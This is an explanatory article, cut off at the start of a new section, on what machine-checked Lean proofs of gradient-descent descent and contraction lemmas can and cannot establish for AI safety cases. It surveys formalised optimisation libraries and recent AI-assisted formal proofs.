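# What machine-checked lemmas can support in AI safety arguments

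## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, in enough detail that a computer program called a *proof assistant* can verify every inference. Mathematicians use proof assistants to settle whether long or disputed proofs are right. Engineers have used them to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, according to *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post by the formal verification company Galois.

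Training a model repeats the same computation many times, and some properties of that computation can be proved mathematically. For example, a small enough training step does not raise the model's error, and certain penalties bring different training runs closer together. A proved statement that serves as a step in a larger proof is called a *lemma*. An argument that an AI system is safe might cite lemmas like these. A lemma that a computer has checked line by line may well be the most certain part of the argument, but most of what the argument needs must be established in other ways.

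### Lean and its kernel

Most of the recent work uses the proof assistant Lean. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013 while at Microsoft, and the non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) has led its development since 2023. A community of contributors maintains Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that most Lean projects start from.

Someone who works in Lean writes definitions, a *formal statement* (the theorem as it stands in Lean's language) and a proof, which can call on automation for the routine steps. Lean expands the proof into a fully explicit object and passes it to the *kernel*, a small section of code that does the final checking. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, the kernel works from basic logical axioms and looks for gaps. It makes no difference to the kernel who or what produced the proof.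 A language model that makes frequent mistakes can still deliver a proof worth trusting, since a mistaken step should not get past the check. (Lean has had bugs, like any software, and programmers have written independent kernels in other languages so that one can check another.)

The kernel checks that a given proof proves a given formal statement. A person has to read the statement to find out whether it means what its author intended. A statement can also be formalized without being proved, as with the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis, although nobody had a proof. In a list of problems from the American Institute of Mathematics, the hypothesis is one line of Lean ending in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

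### Hypotheses and conclusions

Every theorem is a conditional statement, and its proof establishes only that the *conclusion* follows from the assumptions, or *hypotheses*. In Fermat's Last Theorem, the hypotheses are that a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and the conclusion is that aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The conclusion can fail when n = 2, since 3² + 4² = 5², but this doesn't contradict the theorem because it covers only n greater than 2.

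A large proof consists of thousands of such conditionals, and the conclusion of one must exactly match a hypothesis of the next. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's theorem. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College mathematician who runs a separate project to formalise the theorem, pointed out in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof's main argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean proof covers the odd "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37. Together the two arguments cover every odd prime exponent.

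A proof can also depend on hypotheses that are declared as axioms and don't appear in the theorem's statement. In late November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math published Lean proofs of seven theorems that extend the Riemann Hypothesis to two large classes of number systems. Inc. Russia reports that the code takes three previously published theorems as axioms, so the check establishes the results only if those three are true and the company transcribed them correctly. Nobody had done a full independent check when that report appeared. Anthropic says the Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean accepts both kinds of proof, so a reader who knows only that a proof compiled can't tell whether it assumes anything beyond the standard axioms.

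### One training update, in Lean

A model such as a neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called its *parameters*. A large model has billions of them. The *loss*, f(x), is a single number that measures how badly the model does on its training data when its parameters have the values x. The *gradient* of the loss, written ∇f(x), is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. A *training update* is one step that changes the parameters. The simplest kind, gradient descent, moves them a short way against the gradient, from x to x − η∇f(x), where η (eta) is a step size the engineers choose.

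In a toy version of this, the model has one parameter x and its loss is (a/2)x². The slope at x is ax, so the update takes x to x − ηax. The Lean statement below is about that single step, and is an illustration, not an extract from any library.

```lean
theorem step_lowers_loss (a x η : ℝ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hη : 0 < η) (hs : η * a < 2) :
    a / 2 * (x - η * (a * x)) ^ 2 ≤ a / 2 * x ^ 2 := by
  sorry
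```

In words, let a, x and η be real numbers, and suppose that a is positive (hypothesis `ha`), η is positive (`hη`) and ηa is less than 2 (`hs`). Then the loss after the step is no greater than the loss before it. The hypotheses are in brackets, and the conclusion follows the last colon before `:=`. The missing proof is short. The new parameter is (1 − ηa)x, so the step multiplies the loss by (1 − ηa)², which is less than 1 because ηa lies between 0 and 2.

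For example, with a = 10 and η = 0.1, the step lands exactly on the minimum. With the same a and η = 0.3, the product ηa is 3, so the step takes x to −2x and the loss quadruples. The theorem is still true in the second case, but it does not apply because `hs` fails.

The name `step_lowers_loss` is also only a label for human readers, and the kernel would accept the same proof under the name `model_is_safe`. Even `step_lowers_loss` slightly overstates the result, because the loss does not change at x = 0. The formal text states a fact about three real numbers and does not refer to a model, data or a computer. A reader connects it to training by interpreting a as the curvature of a loss and η as a setting in a program.

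### Two directions of extension

We need four more terms to connect a lemma like this to a judgement about an actual AI system. A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program or system must do. A *component* is a part with its own specification, such as the routine that performs the training updates or a filter that blocks certain outputs. The *system* is all the components together with their environment, including the people who use it or try to misuse it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

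The lemma shows only that one step does not raise the loss, which adds little to a safety case until someone extends it to a larger theorem, and from there to a claim about behaviour. The extended argument has to cover where many thousands of steps end up, with billions of parameters and a loss function far more complicated than a parabola. It then has to cover what a model with a low loss does on inputs that were not in its training data, and after that, what the system around the model does with its outputs. Each stage adds new hypotheses, and these become less mathematical, from assumptions about the shape of a function to assumptions about what users will ask for.

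Somebody also has to extend the lemma downwards, from ideal mathematical objects to the program that runs. The x in the Lean statement is a real number, but a computer stores a rounded value. The statement uses the exact slope of the loss, whereas training code usually estimates it from a sample of the data. That code also relies on software libraries, a compiler and chips that are not part of the theorem. A *refinement* is a proof that a more concrete object, such as code, behaves as a more abstract one, such as an algorithm over real numbers. Such proofs exist for serious software. Lean FRO's published timeline includes Microsoft's use of Lean, through a toolchain called Aeneas, to verify production cryptographic algorithms. It also includes the May 2026 release of TorchLean, which connects Lean with PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and training neural networks.

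A safety argument needs to show both that the training code implements its algorithm correctly and that the algorithm produces a safe model. A program could carry out gradient descent exactly and still produce a model that gives dangerous advice, because the loss did not penalise such advice. And a strong theorem about what the trained model will do does not apply if the training code has a plus sign where the theorem has a minus.

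### Why the question matters now

Until recently, writing the proof took the most work. Galois says that writing proofs for tools like Lean is slow and error-prone even for experts. Buzzard had £1 million and five years for his Fermat project, and he had promised only to reduce the theorem to what mathematicians knew in the 1980s. In August 2026 a team of AI agents running Anthropic's Claude model formalised the whole proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, which makes it more than five times the size of Mathlib. Buzzard compiled the code himself, ran an independent tool that compares what a proof proves with what it should prove, and found that the proof passed.

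The run took only eleven days, but it was not necessarily cheap. It consumed about six billion tokens (fragments of text) of model output, and Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more money than he was given. Smaller results seem possible on modest budgets. Anthropic says its researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to get a full formal proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a substantial result in number theory, in three days. This is the vendor's own account, but the trend toward cheaper formal proofs is hard to doubt.

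The Fermat proof followed a route that mathematicians already knew, but the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis did not. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof with Claude, and released it as some 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it. In a joint statement endorsed by the Lean FRO and quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct, the two things described above. The checkers included Lean's official kernel and several independent ones. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, some extra procedures were still running on 22 November, including a repeat check of the full exported proof with the official kernel, but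 the independent checks that had finished had found no errors. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo replicated the checks and also found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has its own procedure, which includes a wait of at least two years.

Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand every argument in his own proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as valuable both for certainty and for the understanding they give, and a kernel supplies only the certainty. Certainty alone is probably enough for a safety argument, as long as the people who rely on the argument understand the hypotheses. They do not need to follow the steps from hypotheses to conclusion if the kernel has checked them.

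Whole reference works are also being formalised. The Stacks Project is an open textbook of algebra and geometry that mathematicians have been building since 2005. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta reports the company's announcement that its agents have translated the book's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. The company hopes that others will build new proofs on the result. A study of other AI-written proofs gives some reason for caution about how well such proofs serve as building blocks. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib. He measured, among other things, how much of the possible saving in length each proof achieved by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving and Mathlib's 73%.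 Among proofs that call no automation, the gap was narrower, at 55% against 86%.

Checked proofs are becoming plentiful, but in the mathematical cases much of the work of getting the premises right was already done. In the Fermat run, humans wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, which matched Mathlib's existing statement of a claim whose meaning nobody had disputed since 1637. The agents wrote the thousands of intermediate statements themselves, and other agents caught several false ones early. Missing a false one would only have wasted time, because a false statement has no proof and so the final theorem could not have rested on it. A human reader had to vouch only for the one-line goal and the definitions behind it.

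Nobody has a line like that for "this AI system is safe". The New York Times reporter Metz notes that someone has to formally specify how an application should behave before anyone can verify it, and that its designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports a similar warning from experts, that correct and incorrect are clearly separated in mathematics but harder to tell apart in programs. Even within mathematics, Buzzard had always resisted the idea of trusting AI to formalise definitions, as he wrote on the Lean Zulip forum (2025).

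Showing that a lemma's hypotheses hold is as difficult as choosing the right statement. In the toy lemma, `hs` requires that η times a be less than 2. The engineers choose η, and they know a because they wrote down the parabola. A real network comes with no such formula for its curvature, which varies from place to place and changes during training, so even with a faster prover, someone has to measure or bound it for the particular model and training run.

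## What do the descent and contraction lemmas say, and which versions have been checked?

The general lemmas allow any number of parameters and replace the fixed curvature a of the toy lemma `step_lowers_loss` with a bound on how fast the gradient can change. The *descent lemma* gives a lower bound on how much one gradient step lowers the loss. The *contraction lemma* needs a stronger assumption, under which every step brings two training runs closer together. Descent can hold without contraction, and both can hold for a run that produces a useless model.

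Below, ‖v‖ is the length of a list of numbers v (the square root of the sum of their squares), and u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries.

### The descent lemma

A loss f is *L-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

For the parabola (a/2)x², L is just a. An L-smooth loss need not be bowl-shaped, and can have any number of valleys and ridges.

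The derivation starts by comparing f with its tangent. Walk in a straight line from x to y, and let g(t) = f(x + t(y − x)) be the loss after a fraction t of the walk. The slope of g at the start is ∇f(x)·(y − x). By L-smoothness the slope at t exceeds this by at most Lt‖y − x‖². Adding up the slopes from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

So the loss never rises above its tangent by more than a parabola of curvature L. Now let y be the point that a gradient step reaches, x − η∇f(x). The middle term becomes −η‖∇f(x)‖², the last becomes (Lη²/2)‖∇f(x)‖², and together they give the descent lemma:

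f(x − η∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x)‖².

The gain grows in proportion to η, but the curvature term that offsets it grows with η², so it outweighs the gain when the step is long enough. The bracket is positive only for η below 2/L. At larger steps the lemma is still true, but its right-hand side is above f(x), so it no longer guarantees a decrease. The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions on f, because the two sides are equal for the parabola (L/2)x². The guaranteed decrease is greatest at η = 1/L, where it is ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L).

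Over K steps the decreases add up, and their total cannot exceed the distance from the starting loss f(x₀) to a floor f_low that the loss never goes below (often 0). At least one of the K gradients must therefore be small:

smallest ‖∇f(x_k)‖² ≤ (f(x₀) − f_low) / (Kη(1 − Lη/2)).

Suppose L = 10, η = 0.1, the starting loss is 5 and the floor is 0. After 10,000 steps, the bound on the smallest squared gradient length is 0.01, so at least one gradient in the run had length at most 0.1. Under this bound, guaranteeing half that length takes four times as many steps.

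A small gradient can occur near a minimum, near a saddle point, or on a slope that keeps getting flatter without reaching a minimum. For example, log(1 + e⁻ˣ), the loss of a simple classifier on a data point it already gets right, is smooth and positive but has no minimum. Gradient descent lowers this loss at every step, as the lemma requires, while x grows towards infinity.

### Contraction and Banach's theorem

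Contraction needs information about second derivatives. The *Hessian* of a loss F is the table of its second derivatives at a point, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of F in a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose that all these curvatures lie between μ and L, at every point. Write T(x) = x − η∇F(x) for the gradient step, and take two runs that are currently at x and y. The difference between their gradients is H(x − y), where H is the average of the Hessian along the line from y to x. After one step the runs are therefore separated by

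T(x) − T(y) = (I − ηH)(x − y),

where I is the identity matrix. In a direction where H has curvature h, the step multiplies the separation by 1 − ηh. Since h lies between μ and L, the worst case is at one end or the other:

‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ q‖x − y‖, with q = max(|1 − ημ|, |1 − ηL|).

The factor q is below 1 exactly when μ is positive and η is between 0 and 2/L. The descent lemma has the same limit on the step size but no condition on μ. That condition is much stricter, because it requires F to curve upwards in every direction at every point (to be *strongly convex*). The smallest possible q is (L − μ)/(L + μ), reached with a step size of 2/(μ + L). If L is a thousand times μ, this q is about 0.998, and the runs take about 2,300 steps to get a hundred times closer.

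*Banach's fixed-point theorem* turns this one-step fact into a statement about the whole run. Let X be a non-empty complete metric space, which means a set with a notion of distance and no missing limit points (lists of n real numbers qualify). Let T map X to itself, and suppose that one fixed number q below 1 satisfies d(T(x), T(y)) ≤ q·d(x, y) for all x and y. Then T has exactly one fixed point x*, and from any starting point

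d(x_k, x*) ≤ qᵏ·d(x₀, x*).

The proof is short. Each move is at most q times as long as the one before, so the total length of all future moves is bounded by a convergent geometric series, and the sequence converges to a limit. T maps this limit to itself. If T had two fixed points, the distance between them would be at most q times itself, so it would be zero and the points would be the same. Mathlib includes the theorem.

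The contraction lemma needs a single q below 1 that works for every pair of points. With the loss log(1 + e⁻ˣ) and a small step size, any two runs get strictly closer at every step, but the curvature falls to zero as x grows, so the shrinking factor approaches 1 and there is no fixed point. When μ is positive, the gradient step has a fixed point, which is the minimum of F and the only point where ∇F is zero.

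### What a penalty contributes

Few losses have a positive μ of their own, but engineers can supply one by regularisation. This replaces the loss f with F(x) = f(x) + (λ/2)‖x‖², which adds λ to the curvature in every direction. If f is convex, with curvatures between 0 and some L_f, then those of F lie between λ and L_f + λ. So μ = λ, which the engineers chose and do not have to measure. The upper limit on curvature also rises, so the step size must now stay below 2/(L_f + λ).

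Neural network losses are not convex. If the curvature of f goes as low as −ρ, the curvature of F goes as low as λ − ρ, so contraction requires λ > ρ. With a weaker penalty, two nearby runs move apart in at least one direction.

One can always make λ large enough for the lemma to apply, but the runs then converge to the minimum of F, where ∇f(x) = −λx, and f can be high there. Take f(x) = cos x, whose curvature ranges from −1 to 1, and set λ = 1.5. The curvatures of F lie between 0.5 and 2.5, so a step size of 0.4 gives q = 0.8. Runs from every starting point converge to x = 0, where cos x has its maximum. The example is contrived, since the penalty is centred on a maximum of f, but the lemma's hypotheses allow it.

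### A quadratic with curvatures 0 and 9

For example, the loss f(u, v) = (9/2)(v − 1)² has curvature 0 in the u direction, since u has no effect on the loss, and 9 in the v direction. A penalty with λ = 1 raises these curvatures to 1 and 10. Each row below gives the factors by which one step multiplies the separation between two runs in u and in v.

| λ | η | Factor for u | Factor for v | q | Outcome |
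|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | converges to u = 0, v = 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | v converges to 1, u never moves |
| 0 | 0.21 | 1 | −0.89 | 1 | v converges to 1, u never moves |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.79 | −1.1 | 1.1 | diverges |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.5 | 1.5 | diverges |

With the penalty and η = 0.1, q is 0.9. Since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097, 44 steps cut the distance between any two runs by a factor of at least 100.

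Without the penalty, q is 1, and two runs that start with different values of u keep that difference for ever. But this run has a lower loss, which is what most engineers care about. Its error in v falls tenfold at each step, so the loss falls a hundredfold each step and goes to zero. Contraction guarantees that runs agree, which helps to show that a result does not depend on the random starting point, but it does not guarantee a low loss.

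The penalised run stops at v = 0.9 instead of 1, and its unpenalised loss there is 0.045. In general it stops at v = 9/(9 + λ), so a stronger penalty moves that point further from the minimum of f. Adding the regulariser also makes the run diverge in the rows for η = 0.21, because that step size is below the limit of 2/9 for f but above the limit of 2/10 for F.

### Checked proofs for exact gradients

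The most complete library of this material is Optlib, which a group at Peking University wrote in Lean. *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its contents. The group proves the quadratic upper bound behind the descent lemma, assuming that f has a derivative at every point and that the derivative changes by at most l times the distance moved. The proof moves from x to y as above, but uses a mean-value theorem instead of the integral. The descent lemma then follows by one substitution.

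Optlib bundles gradient descent with its assumptions, all of which anyone applying the theorem must supply: a sequence of points, a positive step size a, a gradient that is correct everywhere, its constant l, and the requirement that every point follows from the last by the update rule. If f is also convex and a is at most 1/l, the loss after k steps exceeds the loss at a comparison point x* by at most ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2ak). Textbooks take x* to be the minimum, but Li and colleagues found from the formal proof that it can be any point. The theorem does not cover step sizes between 1/l and 2/l, though the descent lemma shows that they still lower the loss.

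A second convergence theorem assumes that f is strongly convex with constant m and that a is at most 2/(m + l). Each step then multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by at most 1 − 2aml/(m + l). In the worked example (m = 1, l = 10, a = 0.1), that factor is about 0.818, so the distance is guaranteed to shrink at least a hundredfold after 46 steps, close to the 44 above.

This theorem is about the distance from one run to the minimum, whereas contraction is about any two runs. The gap is small. Optlib also has a checked proof that, for such functions,

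(∇f(x) − ∇f(y))·(x − y) ≥ (ml/(m + l))‖x − y‖² + (1/(m + l))‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖².

Expanding ‖T(x) − T(y)‖² and inserting this inequality leaves gradient terms that are zero or negative whenever a is at most 2/(m + l). Dropping them gives ‖T(x) − T(y)‖² ≤ (1 − 2aml/(m + l))‖x − y‖² for every pair x and y, so Mathlib's version of Banach's theorem applies. The argument doesn't use the Hessian, so it also covers losses that have no second derivative.

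Optlib also covers methods for losses with corners. The subgradient method replaces the gradient with the slope of any line that touches the loss from below. In the paper's prose theorem, the points themselves converge to the solution, but the Lean version proves only that the best loss so far converges to the minimum. The proximal gradient method splits the objective into a smooth part f and a part h that may have corners, and handles h by solving a small minimisation problem at each step. If h is the penalty (λ/2)‖x‖², this step divides the parameters by 1 + tλ, where t is the step size. Nesterov's acceleration adds a kind of momentum and improves the guaranteed bound on the excess loss after k steps from order 1/k to order 1/k².

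All of these convergence theorems assume convexity. Zhang and Shum (2026) report in *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* that Optlib's developers have since moved on to non-convex problems. The later work covers block coordinate descent, which updates one group of parameters at a time, and uses the *Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property*. Near a flat point, this condition relates the length of the gradient to how far the loss is above its value at that point. With it, one can prove that a run that stays in a bounded region converges to a single point, which the summed descent lemma does not guarantee.

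Zhang and Shum formalise *line search*, which chooses a step size without requiring L, a constant engineers rarely know. Backtracking line search starts with a trial step α₀ and multiplies it by a factor γ below 1 until the loss has fallen by at least c₁ times the decrease predicted from the slope (the Armijo condition). Their main result is Zoutendijk's theorem, which bounds the sum, over all steps, of cos²θ_k‖∇f(x_k)‖², where θ_k is the angle between the search direction and the direction of steepest descent. For plain gradient descent the cosine is 1, and the theorem closely resembles the summed descent lemma.

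The Lean version's hypothesis `hdesc_all` requires the negative gradient to be a direction of strict descent at every point. At a minimum the gradient is zero and no direction is one of strict descent, so the theorem excludes every loss that has a minimum, including the parabola. Another hypothesis, `hwolfe_all`, assumes that each backtracking step also satisfies the Wolfe curvature condition, which backtracking does not ensure. The condition requires the slope along the search direction to have flattened by a factor c₂ below 1.

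With a single parameter, these hypotheses contradict each other, so the theorem is true only because nothing satisfies them. A continuous gradient that is never zero keeps the same sign, so the Wolfe condition makes it shrink by at least the factor c₂ at every step. The steps then have a finite total length, so the run approaches some point, and the gradient at that point is zero, which contradicts the assumption that it is never zero. With more parameters the hypotheses may be consistent, but they still exclude any loss with a minimum.

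The fault looks repairable, since the iteration could stop when it reaches a zero gradient. The Wolfe condition is probably unnecessary here too. By the descent lemma, any step up to 2(1 − c₁)/L passes the Armijo test, so backtracking never returns a step shorter than the smaller of α₀ and 2γ(1 − c₁)/L. Zhang and Shum have already repaired worse faults in an earlier version, which Lean had also accepted. They report that it defined L-smoothness with a bound for every positive L, which only a constant gradient can satisfy, and took as axioms two statements about length that are false for the norm it was using.

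Machines now also find new theorems of this kind. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) presents AutoOPT, which first computes numerically which step sizes give the best worst-case guarantee. It then has a language model guess the exact formulas and a proof, and checks the proof in Lean. The researchers ran the agents from a laptop with a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription. AutoOPT produced a method for smooth convex losses, called lemniscate acceleration, that brings the squared gradient down to at most ϖ⁴L²‖x₀ − x*‖²/(N + 1)⁴ after N steps, where ϖ is about 2.622. With L = 10 and a start one unit from the minimum, the bound after 99 steps is about 0.00005. The summed descent lemma gives about 1 in the same situation, but it does not assume convexity.

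AutoOPT's other result is an exact description of ITEM-f, a method for strongly convex losses that was previously known only as tables of numbers. With curvatures between 1 and 10, ITEM-f needs 14 steps to guarantee a ten-thousandfold cut in excess loss, while gradient descent at η = 0.1 needs 44. Both methods use exact gradients and a prescribed array of step sizes.

### Checked proofs for noisy gradients

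Gradient descent with a gradient estimated from a sample of the data is called *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). Suppose the estimate is correct on average, given everything that has happened so far, and its error has variance at most σ². The same derivation as before then gives a bound on the expected loss after a step:

f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x)‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

The last term is new. It hardly matters when the gradient is large, but near a minimum it outweighs the decrease, and the expected loss can go up. Gradient noise also weakens the contraction result. In the worked example, if the slope in u has an independent error of variance 1 at each step and q = 0.9, the run still heads for the fixed point, but u ends up fluctuating around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23 instead of settling there.

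The classical remedy, from Robbins and Monro in 1951, is to let the step sizes η_n shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky proved a more general theorem, which Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, checked in Coq, an older proof assistant than Lean. It concerns a process of the form X_{n+1} = T_n(X₁, …, X_n) + W_n, in which T_n is the intended move and W_n is noise that averages zero given the past. The noise variances must have a finite sum. The intended move must satisfy

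|T_n(x₁, …, x_n) − x*| ≤ max(α_n, (1 + β_n)|x_n − x*| − γ_n),

where the numbers α_n, β_n and γ_n are non-negative, α_n tends to 0, the β_n have a finite sum and the γ_n an infinite one. So outside a shrinking zone around the target x*, each move must make progress of at least γ_n, apart from a small relative error β_n. The conclusion is that X_n converges to x* with probability 1.

For SGD on the parabola (a/2)x² with η_n = 1/(n + 1), the intended move takes x to (1 − η_n a)x, and the noise term is η_n times the sampling error. The noise variances have a finite sum because the squared step sizes do. Once η_n a is below 1, we can take α_n = 1/log(n + 1), γ_n = η_n aα_n and β_n = 0. A constant step size fails because the noise variances then sum to infinity.

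Vajjha and colleagues proved the theorem for real-valued variables, so their proof covers a model with one parameter. Versions for many dimensions have been proved on paper, including one by Robbins and Siegmund. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) uses the Robbins and Siegmund version in Lean for two reinforcement-learning algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning.

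Li, Chen and Wang (2026) prove a much sharper result for SGD in *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, which came with its own Lean development in September 2026. They consider smooth convex losses in any number of dimensions and seek a bound that holds simultaneously at every step of an infinite run. People stop training when the results look good, and a guarantee for step 10,000 alone does not cover a stopping time that depends on the data. They prove that some fixed schedule of step sizes achieves a bound of order h(n)/√n at every step n if and only if the series Σ 1/h(2ʲ)² converges. For example, h(n) = log n works, but h(n) = √(log n) does not, because the series becomes a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which diverges. The "only if" half, which has been checked, limits what any schedule fixed in advance can achieve. The schedule they construct depends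 on L, the noise level σ and a bound R on the initial distance to the minimum, so using it requires values for all three.

The table collects the hypotheses. Gradients are exact except in the last two rows, and x* is a minimum unless the row states otherwise.

| Source | Theorem | Hypotheses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (Optlib) | Quadratic upper bound | derivative exists everywhere and is l-Lipschitz | f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (l/2)‖y − x‖² |
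| Li and colleagues (Optlib) | Gradient descent, convex | f convex; gradient l-Lipschitz, l > 0; fixed step 0 < a ≤ 1/l; x* any point | f(x_k) − f(x*) ≤ ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2ak) |
| Li and colleagues (Optlib) | Gradient descent, strongly convex | as above, but f m-strongly convex with m > 0, x* a minimum, 0 < a ≤ 2/(m + l) | squared distance to x* shrinks by the factor 1 − 2aml/(m + l) per step |
| Li and colleagues (Optlib) | Proximal gradient | finite dimension; f and h convex; ∇f L-Lipschitz, L > 0; h continuous; f + h attains its minimum; 0 < t ≤ 1/L | excess of f + h at most ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2kt) |
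| Li and colleagues (Optlib) | Nesterov acceleration, first form | finite dimension; f and h convex, f smooth; (1 − γ_k)t_k/γ_k² ≤ t_{k−1}/γ_{k−1}² | excess of f + h of order 1/k² |
| Zhang and Shum, on later Optlib work | Non-convex block methods | Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property (the only condition their summary names) | convergence |
| Zhang and Shum | Zoutendijk, for backtracking gradient descent | ∇f L-Lipschitz, L > 0; f bounded below; Armijo condition holds for all small enough steps; gradient nowhere zero; Wolfe conditions hold at every step; c₁, c₂, γ in (0, 1); α₀ > 0 | sum of cos²θ_k‖∇f(x_k)‖² at most L(f(x₀) − f_low)/(c₁(1 − c₂)) |
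| Kim and colleagues | Lemniscate acceleration | f convex, L-smooth, with a minimum | ‖∇f(x_N)‖² ≤ ϖ⁴L²‖x₀ − x*‖²/(N + 1)⁴ |
| Kim and colleagues | ITEM-f | f L-smooth and μ-strongly convex | excess loss at most 4(1 − √(μ/L))²ᴺ times the initial excess |
| Vajjha and colleagues (Coq) | Dvoretzky | real-valued process; T_n measurable; noise averages zero given the past; finite sum of variances; the bound on T_n above | X_n converges to the target x* with probability 1 |
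| Li, Chen and Wang | SGD at all times at once | f convex, L-smooth, with a minimum within R of the start; fresh samples; errors average zero given the past and have light tails; h eventually non-decreasing and o(√n) | a bound of order h(n)/√n is achievable if and only if Σ 1/h(2ʲ)² converges |

### Optimisers for large models

Engineers seldom train large models with plain SGD. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) is the broadest attempt to check the alternatives. It describes a system of language-model agents that takes a published algorithm, its convergence theorem and the proof, and builds a full Lean version. The system has done this for 33 algorithms, in about 490,000 lines with no `sorry`. Most of the algorithms come from a textbook by Guanghui Lan. The others include Lion and MARS, two optimisers for neural networks, and AMSGrad, a variant of the popular optimiser Adam. The 33 also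 include STORM, SPIDER and PAGE, whose theorems bound the gradient for noisy, non-convex problems. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate Lean proof by Ben Cassie, for SGD with bounded noise.

The most useful product may be the list of 28 errors and gaps that the agents found in the published sources. Several concern the same hypotheses as the lemmas above. The theorem for PAGE allows any step size up to a maximum, but its count of the steps needed is right only at the maximum. For example, on the parabola x²/2, starting at x = 1, the printed theorem allows a step size of 0.001 and implies an average gradient of at most 0.1 within 100 steps, but the actual gradient is still above 0.9. The theorem for Lion has a similar flaw, since it sets a maximum step size but no minimum, and a run with tiny enough steps stays close to its starting point. The MARS algorithm clips large updates, but the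 published proof leaves out the clipping. The repaired Lean theorem covers only runs in which the clipping never takes effect.

Textbooks often assume that the gradient estimate is correct on average at each fixed x, but the proofs need it to be correct on average at the point the run has reached, given the steps that led there. If the code reuses one coin flip as the noise at every step, the first condition holds but the second fails. Wang and colleagues reuse a coin flip this way in one of Lan's accelerated methods and get an expected error of 0.211 after five steps, above the textbook's bound of 0.167. Drawing fresh samples at every step removes the problem.

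Lean's kernel guarantees the proofs of these theorems, but language models did most of the comparing of each formal statement with its source. The average rating was about 6.3 out of 7 on the fifteen algorithms that human experts also rated, and a 6 on their scale still permits a few minor hidden assumptions.

ProofLoom's 33 algorithms do not include Adam itself, AdamW (Adam with a form of regularisation) or Muon, which are among the usual choices for large language models. A search found no machine-checked convergence proof of Adam, though one may exist. Reddi, Kale and Kumar introduced AMSGrad in 2018 after constructing a simple convex problem on which Adam fails to converge. Any convergence theorem for Adam needs hypotheses that exclude their example, which is a reason to expect a proof to be difficult.

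Neither lemma in this section applies directly to optimisers such as Adam. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so the step is no longer −η∇f(x) and the single limit of 2/L on η does not apply. Adam also carries running averages from step to step, so a contraction proof would have to show that two runs get closer in these averages as well as in their parameters.

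AdamW also changes the penalty. In plain gradient descent, adding (λ/2)‖x‖² to the loss is the same as shrinking the parameters by a factor 1 − ηλ at each step. This equivalence fails in AdamW, which shrinks the parameters but leaves the penalty out of the gradient it rescales. In the quadratic example with λ = 0.5 and exact gradients, the penalised minimum is at v = 0.947, but an AdamW run that settles does so at almost exactly v = 1. So a checked theorem about the penalty (λ/2)‖x‖² does not cover a model trained using AdamW with "weight decay" set to the same λ.

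## How are lemmas combined into a theorem about a learning system?

Descent and contraction are facts about a list of parameters. The proof of a theorem about a learning system, such as one about the size of its errors on new data, chains lemmas together so that each lemma's conclusion satisfies a hypothesis of the next.

### What has to match

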